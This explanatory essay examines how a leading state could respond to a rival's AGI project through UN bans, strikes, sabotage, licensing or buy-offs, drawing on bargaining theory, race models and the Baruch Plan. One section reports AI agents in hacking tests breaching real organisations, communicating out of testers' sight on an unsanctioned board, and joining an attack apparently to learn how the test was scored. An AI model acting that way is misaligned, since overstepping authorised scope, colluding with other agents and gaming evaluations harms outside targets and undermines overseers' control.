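# How a leading state could respond to a rival's AGI: bans, airstrikes, licensing and buy-offs

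## The decision a leading state would face

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. If one state (the leader) came close to building AGI while another (the rival) followed a few months behind, the leader would have to decide how to respond. It might try to get the rival's project outlawed, bomb it, pay the rival to stop, or leave the project alone. In 2026 the leader is the United States and the nearest rival is China.

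Definitions of AGI vary. Each paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, uses its own. Most describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. US officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so their statements about it may refer only to today's systems.

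Training and running AI takes compute, meaning chips and the processing they do. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released in November 2025, and (much less confidently) 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August. Training produces the model weights, a file of numbers that makes up the finished system. A missile can hit the large buildings that house the chips, but anyone who obtains the weights can copy them, though a copy still needs chips to run on. Some companies, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish their weights. According to NDTV, developers can then customise these "open-weight" models and run them without going through the maker's service.

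### Why AGI might settle a rivalry, and why it might not

All the drastic options respond to the fear that AGI would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states. One way to gain such a lead is to automate AI research. That research is mostly software work, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, so a model that codes on its own can help to build its successor. If each generation speeds up the next, a head start of a few months becomes a widening gap in capability. The leader could then use its systems for cyber operations, weapons design and, at the extreme, finding and disabling the rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. Anthropic, a US laboratory with a commercial stake in the outcome, urges American policymakers to "lock in" the country's lead while they still can.

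James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the RAND collection, doubts that a state with AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the strike would be enormously complex and the attacker could not rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, randomised movements, computers cut off from any network and other ways of delivering its weapons. He argues that even a state with a massive economic and conventional military advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. He worries more about small groups using AGI to make biological or chemical weapons.

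Another doubt is about when the benefits of AGI would arrive. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the first country to build AGI would gain them over years, as firms and ministries put the technology to use, and would also start to suffer accidents. A country that reached AGI second but handled the accidents better could end up ahead. He borrows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's comparison to a sprint to the technology followed by a marathon of adoption. Jackson's argument covers only futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, so it describes what to expect without a runaway lead but does not rule one out. China's government may already be focusing on adoption. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a congressional committee on China, said that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and public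 services, and do not aim at AGI at all.

Fearon's argument seems strong against the prospect of conquest. It is weaker against coercion below the nuclear threshold, and a leading state could do a great deal of that through cyberattacks or economic pressure. Even if the argument is right, governments may not act on it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. A state might attack to prevent an AGI-enabled first strike even if such a strike is technically impossible.

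### How far ahead the United States is

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index of general capability since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, in data that run to about the end of 2025.

The official American estimate is slightly longer. On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used results from 16 sets of tests to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that a model's chance of success depends on the difference between the two. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before.

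DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one mathematics competition, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the unpublished ones deserve more weight. CAISI is hardly neutral, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

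Later evidence is mixed on whether America still leads China in AI. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding, and Axios responded with *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within a week, government testers found that K3 still trailed the best American models, at least in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached on average step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 gained full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in 20.

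The British institute's wider comparison nonetheless shows the gap narrowing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its finding that recent open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, near the top of the four-to-seven-month range.

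The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an October finding by Bloomberg Intelligence that the gap had reached a record low. Chinese models were 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. However, a difference in scores does not convert into months, and other benchmarks show very different gaps. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the best American model at 65 points on a broad index and the best Chinese one at 47. It projected that China would lag by up to nine months if the United States keeps chips and model outputs out of Chinese hands. Most estimates given in months fall between four and nine, and a lead of six to eight months is a reasonable working figure.

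Any such figure needs two corrections. Laboratories keep their best models to themselves for a while before release, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. The usual measure is also backward-looking, because it counts the time since the leader was at the rival's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. The leader needs to know the forward-looking gap but can only forecast it.

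That forecast depends partly on what the leader does. According to Institute for Progress work reported by ChinaTalk, American laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A leader that stopped publishing or selling its best models might therefore gain some months.

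The leading state would still have little time. New START, a nuclear treaty between two governments with decades of practice at arms control, took about a year to negotiate and ten more months to enter into force. A state with an eight-month lead would have to recognise that it had AGI, judge how close the rival was, choose a policy and carry it out before the rival built AGI too. A war plan drawn up that quickly would rest on limited intelligence about which buildings mattered and whether copies of the weights existed elsewhere. Pausing to think also uses up the lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports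 that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

### The options and the tests they must pass

A leading state has seven broad options. It could ask the United Nations to ban AGI projects, ideally through the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It could negotiate a treaty ban among the few states able to build AGI. It could bomb the rival's data centres. It could sabotage them by cyberattack or other covert means. It could license the rival's systems, allowing them to run within limits that it sets and inspecting them for compliance. It could buy the rival off with money, a share of what AGI produces or a say in how the leading state's system is used. Or it could take no special action and rely on staying ahead and on ordinary nuclear deterrence.

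Whether any of these would work depends on credibility and stability. A threat or promise is credible if others expect its maker to carry it out. An arrangement is stable if no party gains by breaking it, even as capabilities change. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres may fail because the rival doesn't believe that anyone would risk nuclear war over a computing project. A promise to share the wealth from AGI can fail even when the leader means it. In a few years the leader may be so strong that the rival could do nothing if the leader broke its promise, and a rival that foresees this will not stop building in exchange for the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

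Military strikes can be preventive or pre-emptive, a distinction politicians often blur. A preventive strike aims to stop a threat that may arise later, while a pre-emptive strike aims to stop an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 was preventive, since the reactor had not begun to operate. Bombing a data centre because the model in training there might give the rival dominance in a year would also be preventive. The raid would be pre-emptive only if the attacker believed the rival was about to use its AI in an assault. Since a training run is not an assault, almost any strike on an unfinished AGI project would be preventive. The attacker would be acting on a forecast about a technology whose builders disagree about what it will do.

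The rival can use most of these means against the leader. China has a veto on the Security Council, as well as missiles and hackers, and can offer concessions in return for American restraint. Licensing is the main exception, because a state that is behind has little control over the leader's system. The rival may even have the stronger motive to use force, since the leader could dominate it by succeeding. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks its deterrent is about to be neutralised. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would respond to such fears by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, in order to deter it.

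A leader therefore has to plan its own protection as well as its moves against the rival. Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project: harden and hide the facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure the other side through transparency and shared technology. But a leader that hides its data centres gives up the openness that might have reassured the rival, and a threat to retaliate does little to deter sabotage that nobody can trace.

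### Whether the leader controls its own AGI

Every option on the list assumes that the leading state controls its own AGI. If it does not, that AGI endangers both states, and stopping the rival would leave this more immediate danger in place.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on the assumption. In July AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations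 during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September OpenAI shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal trials, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

The agents reached real outside targets, and they came from the firms an American government would depend on for AGI. Testers look for such failures, though, and misconfiguration explains part of what they found, none of which amounts to an AI system seizing power. More careful engineering may not remove the problem. Jackson applies to AI the sociologist Charles Perrow's account of "normal accidents", in which complicated and tightly connected systems fail in ways nobody could foresee, whatever safety devices their designers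 add.

News reports give a rival reason to fear the leader's AGI even if it trusts the leader's intentions, because the leader may not be able to control the system. If the leader cannot guarantee how its AGI will behave, it cannot credibly promise that the AGI will leave other states alone.

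## Why threats and promises break down when power is about to shift

A war over AGI would destroy part of what the two states were competing for, so they would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that the war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states sometimes fail to reach such agreements. He argues that an explanation of war must show why a state could not gain more by bargaining, not just that it expected to gain from fighting.

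Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The stronger would have a 70% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.6 to the stronger state and 0.2 to the weaker. Any division that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than war.

States may miss such a bargain because they hide what they know. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than Russia thought. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said so, and a full explanation would have revealed how Japan planned to win. Russia therefore conceded too little, and Japan attacked. A state with a secret AI capability would have the same problem, because demonstrating it could help the rival copy it or defend against it.

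Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause war even between states that know everything about each other. He also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, and being first to AGI seems to be one of these. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that such disputes are commitment problems too. Two states could settle one by lottery, with odds that match their chances in a war, if the loser could bind itself to accept the result.

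### A bargain that the rival would break

In a two-period model, a leader has the military advantage today but expects its rival to build AGI. The periods are before and after the rival succeeds, and the thing in dispute is worth 1 in each. A war today would settle who gets it in both periods. The leader would win with probability 0.7 and suffer damage worth 0.2 from the fighting, so war is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2 to the leader. Once the rival has AGI, the leader's chance of winning falls to 0.1.

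Some peaceful divisions would be better than war for both states. If the leader got everything in the first period and 0.4 in the second, it would have 1.4 in total and the rival would have 0.6. War would give the rival only 0.4 if fighting cost it 0.2 as well.

But the rival would break this agreement in the second period. By then a war would be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 to the leader, so the leader would rather get nothing than fight. The leader can foresee this, so it attacks in the first period, because the best peace it can count on is everything today and nothing later, which is worth 1.

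| Leader's chance of winning today | Its chance once the rival has AGI | Cost of war to the leader | Value of war now | Best peace it can count on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | A bargain exists |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

In the second row, the leader would still have an even chance of winning a war in the second period. That war would be worth 0.3 to it, so the rival has to leave it at least that much. With these numbers, a bargain exists as long as the leader's later chance of winning is at least 0.4. In the third row, the power shift is as bad as in the first, but war costs 0.5, as it might between nuclear powers. The leader still expects to end up with nothing and keeps the peace only because war would be worse.

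The example assumes, as Fearon does, that the rising state dictates the terms in the second period. If the leader could bargain harder then, the rival might concede up to 0.3 to avoid a war that would hurt it too. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to the leader even in the first row, and it would not attack. But a leader that expects to face a rival with AGI can hardly count on winning such concessions.

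Powell finds that war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the states save by not fighting. If the states are patient, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to drop by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the disputed thing that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of it, the state attacks to prevent a drop of more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no drop is large enough to make the state attack. A shift spread over many years may pass peacefully because each step is small, which is one reason a sudden jump in AI capability would be more dangerous than slow growth of the same total size.

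The rival faces the same problem if the leader is about to build AGI first. With the numbers above, the rival would win a war today with probability 0.3, so war is worth 0.4 to it. The leader could match that by giving it 0.4 immediately, even if the rival expected nothing afterwards. In this model, it takes little to satisfy a weak state, but the state must receive the goods before the shift.

Some concessions themselves change the balance of power. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the ground would be stronger in the next dispute. States can make such concessions peacefully if each one shifts power only slightly, but a single large shift may lead to war. Closing an AGI project would be a very large shift, because a rival that dismantled its data centres would lose much of its ability to make the leader keep its side of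 the deal.

Powell also describes how a state may attack even without a sudden shift in power, because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Slantchev's lecture *The Causes of War* (2005) lists these "costs of peace" as a separate mechanism. A leader that had to outspend its rival on chips indefinitely and guard every new model against theft would face such costs.

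### When nobody is sure the shift is coming

The leader in the worked example knows that its rival will succeed, but a real leader could only estimate the odds. If the rival fails, the leader keeps its 0.7 chance of winning and can insist on at least 0.5 in the second period, which makes peace worth 1.5. If the rival succeeds, peace is worth 1. War is worth 1.2 either way. The leader should therefore attack only if it thinks the rival has more than a 60% chance of succeeding. Few intelligence services could justify so precise an estimate, because nobody has built the technology.

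The rival also chooses whether to build. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that this changes the theory, because a rival has no reason to start a weapons programme that the leader can see and would attack. In the example, building openly leads to a war worth 0.4 to the rival, while holding back may let it keep as much as 0.8. War becomes likely when the rival can hope to build in secret, because the leader may then attack on suspicion. It may even attack a state that has no programme, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

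This account only partly fits AGI. Satellites can detect data centres, but not what the chips inside are computing or how good the latest model is. States also want AI for their economies, so a rival might keep developing it even if it knew the leader was watching.

Better information would not always help. Powell points to the late 1930s, when Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and went to war after learning that it could not satisfy him. Similarly, an inspector's finding that the rival was years from AGI would calm the leader, but if the inspector found that the rival was two months away, the leader might attack.

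A large advantage from striking first makes matters worse. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. No agreement between two states can enforce itself if attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. With costs of 0.1 each, this happens if a state would win with probability 0.65 by striking first and 0.4 by waiting. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in the offensive, they did not reason that one side would always want to attack. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly shrink the range of possible bargains, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

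*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this theory to the race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of "pre-emptive" war, mainly because of the commitment problem. Most such wars would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, since they would be fought to forestall a later shift in power.

### What makes a threat credible

A leading state might hope to avoid both war and bargaining by threatening an attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that to make others believe a threat it would rather not carry out, a state has to limit its own freedom to back down. The American garrison in West Berlin, for example, could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but its destruction would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. A state can also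 stake its reputation on a threat. Or it can start a crisis it does not fully control, so that the other side fears a disaster nobody would choose.

Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep another state from acting, from "compellence", which aims to make it do something or stop what it is already doing. Demanding that a rival shut down its AGI project is compellence, which Schelling thought was usually harder than deterrence because the target has to give in visibly and by a deadline.

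The rival must also believe that it will be safe if it complies. A threat to bomb its data centres unless it stops therefore includes a promise not to harm it afterwards. But once the rival has stopped, the leader can finish its own AGI and demand more. So the threat may fail even if the rival is certain that the leader would carry it out, because giving in might be no safer than holding out.

The rival may also doubt that the leader could carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. The lack of a threshold is a serious problem for a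 threat of Schelling's kind, which depends on a clear line such as Soviet troops crossing into West Berlin. Because a model's abilities improve gradually, a government can always put off the decision until the next test result.

### Models of the race

Several researchers have used game theory to study whether countries racing to build AGI could show restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that can each develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. One country always gets AGI first and receives a benefit *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to *x*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for disasters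 such as misuse of AGI, loss of control over it or war.

Against a cautious opponent, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than the shared cost *c*, each country accelerates whatever the other does. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would be better off if neither accelerated. If *c* is larger than the gain, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, so each country needs to be confident that the other will hold back. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the countries race if *c* is 1 but could agree to hold back if *c* is 3.

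Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, in which the countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Restraint can then survive even when the shared cost is low, provided that steady development earns more in the meantime than abandoning restraint would. The nearer AGI is, the larger this advantage has to be. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 1, steady development has to earn 0.11 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, 1 more at a 50% chance, and 9 more at 90%, which is almost as much as the prize for coming first. An agreement that works while AGI is distant could therefore collapse as AGI approaches.

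The model suggests that fear of catastrophe can hold states back if it is strong enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it cannot once the race is under way. "Preemption" in his title means deploying AGI before the rival does, not attacking the rival. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the probability that it proves safe, *D* the damage to each state if it does not, *I* the cost of building it and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the state in second place. The two states can expect:

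- deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- coming second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe would harm the state that waited as much as the one that deployed. It therefore cancels out when a state compares the two lines, and the state deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

Suppose AGI has an even chance of being safe, building it costs 10, each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and second place gets nothing. States deploy once AGI is worth 20, although deploying has a positive expected value only above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". If each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the lower figure stays at 20 but the upper one rises to 1,020.

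Nuclear deterrence works differently in his account. A state that refrains from a first strike survives, so the cost of nuclear war counts only against striking. With the same numbers, a state would not strike until the prize was worth 120, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state waits. If there is even a small chance that the rival will hold back, waiting might avoid the catastrophe, so the threshold now depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. With a one-in-ten chance, the threshold rises from 20 to 30, or to 120 if the loss from the catastrophe would be 1,000.

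In the model by Abraham and colleagues, too, the shared harm gives neither country a reason to slow down if the other is certain to accelerate, because both will suffer it anyway. Tan says that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already in progress. The two papers differ mainly over whether a state should assume that its rival will accelerate. Reliable evidence that the rival had paused would therefore matter a great deal.

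Tan adds that a state may race because it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of building safe AGI at 0.5 and the rival's at 0.4, then with the original numbers its threshold for deployment falls from 20 to zero, so it would deploy an AGI with no economic value just to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. A greater fear of catastrophe strengthens this motive, so Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race by itself.

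One of his remedies is to share the prize. With these numbers, the states would wait as long as their joint interest requires only if the state in second place received about 45% of it. But the treaty he imagines would redistribute the gains after one state has won, when the winner could break it with few consequences. He argues that monitoring helps while both states are far from AGI but can set off a sprint near the end, when the slower state sees that it is about to lose.

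Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a different choice, in which the United States and China can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most growth, but both choose sabotage. AGI "wonder weapons", the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and repeated rounds each make the rivalry worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated rounds can support restraint. Cooperation to stop the spread of AGI becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up for both states, such as misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend).

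None of these papers measures the quantities it uses. They show which beliefs would make a race rational, but cannot show that governments hold those beliefs or that the beliefs are true.

### Does the first to AGI win everything?

The most important of those beliefs is about what the state in second place gets. Tan assumes it gets approximately nothing, because the winner would dominate it in every field. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a state that had extended its lead through automated research could interfere with its adversaries' AI projects while it built an overwhelming economic and military advantage. On this view, a rival eight months behind might never reach AGI.

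In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon rejects most of this. Besides his doubts about a disarming first strike, he argues that nuclear weapons have broken the old link between wealth and conquest. Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the cities behind it. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy the cities without defeating the army first, so a poor country can deter a rich one. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America, with a vastly larger arsenal, has not been able to make North Korea give them up.

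He compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The state that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. A rival that believed its survival was at stake could therefore resist an AGI-armed leader, though each bid would make nuclear war more likely.

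Fearon also expects new weapons to arrive slowly. An AGI might design an excellent drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, settle disputes between departments and train the forces. These delays matter for the commitment problem because a shift in power that takes years gives states time to adjust their bargains. The delays would be shorter if AGI could also run the factories, and Fearon acknowledges that robots may replace some of the people.

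He concedes several exceptions. The first state to use AGI in battle might seize territory that matters less to its opponent than survival. For example, China might disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. His argument would also fail if an AGI could control the minds of enemy leaders, though he thinks this is fanciful. He adds that racing for AGI would make little sense if it could do anything physics permits, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

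Even if nuclear weapons protected the loser from invasion, it might still lose markets or its own AI industry to economic pressure. Second place is probably worth much more than nothing, but less than first. If it were worth 30% of the prize, Tan's threshold would rise from 20 to 50, which would delay the rush to deploy without ending it. In the worked example, nuclear weapons make war more damaging and let the declining state keep more later, and both changes favour peace.

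A government that does not believe Fearon's argument may still attack. If the leader's later chance of winning is really 0.5, it can get up to 1.3 from peace and only 1.2 from war. But if it wrongly estimates that chance at 0.1, it will expect at most 1 from peace and choose war.

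## A ban through the United Nations

Commitment problems arise because no higher authority enforces agreements between states. The UN Security Council comes closest, since all 193 member states promise in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. If the Council banned the rival's AGI project, the leader would have legal backing and, in theory, every other government's help.

### How the Council could ban an AI programme

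The Security Council would first have to find that the programme endangers peace. Under Article 39, in Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council decides whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". A threat need not involve an attack. The Council's members declared in 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to peace, and in 2014 the Council found the same of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

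Members of the UN Security Council could treat an unfinished AGI project as a threat, but they would have little information on which to base that decision. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI, and thinking about how AI bears on Article 39 remains "underdeveloped". Members would probably have to rely on intelligence from the state asking for the ban.

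The next step would be a Chapter VII resolution defining what the rival must stop. Nobody can measure AGI directly, so the drafters might forbid training runs above a fixed amount of compute. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, would be slightly above Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute. The resolution would also need to require the rival to declare its data centres and admit inspectors. While members argued over the details, the Council could call for a temporary halt under Article 40.

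If the rival refused, the Council could impose sanctions under Article 41, which covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade, communications and diplomatic relations. Against an AGI project, the obvious measures would be to stop sales of chips and chipmaking tools to the rival, freeze its companies' assets and bar them from foreign data centres. Every UN member would have to comply, even if it had trade agreements with the rival, because Charter obligations override other treaties. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a member, but it would have its own reasons to cooperate if the rival were China.

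Article 42 allows military action if the Council thinks sanctions would be inadequate or have failed. The Charter's drafters expected states to put forces at the Council's disposal, but no state signed the necessary agreement. The Council instead authorises willing governments to act, as it did in November 1990, when it allowed them to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. A similar resolution could make it lawful for the leader to bomb the rival's data centres. Without one, the leader would have to claim self-defence under Article 51.

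### The veto

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, but a vote against is a veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully. That requirement does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, so China or the United States could veto a ban on its own AI programme.

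On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion that eleven members had supported. In June 1950 the Council recommended military help for South Korea against a Soviet ally, but only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. He returned in August, and no permanent member has repeated the mistake. The other members cannot abolish the veto, because every permanent member would have to ratify the change to the Charter.

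The Council can therefore ban an AGI project only in a state that no permanent member is willing to protect. This power might be useful if a third country tried to build AGI, but it doesn't help the leader against China. The veto also protects the leader, since the United States could block a Chinese proposal to ban American AGI.

### What the General Assembly can do

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, where each member has one vote. A two-thirds majority could call on the rival, or on both states, to stop. But under the Charter the Assembly can only recommend, except on internal matters such as the UN's budget, and members never promised to follow its recommendations.

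In 1950 the Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which lets it meet in an emergency session when a veto blocks the Council and recommend collective measures, including force after an act of aggression. It held such a session after Russia's veto in 2022 and voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

The Assembly can also call a conference to negotiate a treaty. It did this for nuclear weapons, and 122 states voted in July 2017 to adopt a complete ban. But a treaty binds only its parties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. A majority of the world's governments could produce an AGI ban in the same way, but it would not bind the two countries most likely to build AGI.

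### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, about nine of them, and the Soviet Union was trying to build its own. The United States asked the Soviet Union to give up its project before the United States gave up its bombs. That January, the UN General Assembly's first resolution had set up an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada.

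The American proposal grew out of a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of it. The group doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programmes. The same plants could serve power stations or bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what a government intended. The group proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Nations could keep safer activities under licence. A government caught running an enrichment plant would be in breach whatever it meant to do with the uranium. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have plants of their own.

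Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented the plan on 14 June. He added swift punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and he insisted that no permanent member be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls and penalties were working. It would hand over its technical secrets in stages.

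Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of its entry into force. They would discuss international controls later. Each government would punish violations by its own citizens, and the veto would stay.

Each plan required the other side to take the first irreversible step. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory to a survey of uranium deposits and give up its bomb project while America still had bombs. If the Senate had then refused to go further, the Soviets would have had no bomb and would have already revealed where their uranium was. Gromyko's plan would have left the United States without bombs and unable to check whether Soviet laboratories had stopped work on them. Truman told Baruch in July that America should not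 throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm themselves. Stalin had the same worry about giving up the Soviet project first. Moscow also thought that America's friends would control the Authority and, through it, have power over a large part of Soviet industry.

The Commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council. The General Assembly endorsed it that November by 40 votes to six, but the vote had no effect. The Soviets had meanwhile offered periodic inspections of declared sites and then simultaneous treaties on prohibition and control, but the Western states thought the inspections too weak. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

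A better plan might not have changed this. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, days before the Commission voted. The United States also gave him little reason to reconsider. It tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the negotiations, and in August 1946 Congress forbade officials to share atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb.

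A leading state that asked the Council to ban only its rival's AGI would be offering less than Baruch, who promised to end the American monopoly. It would also have less time. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb, but they took four. If the American lead in AI is estimated at six to eight months and that estimate is wrong by the same proportion, the lead would end before a first draft of the ban was finished.

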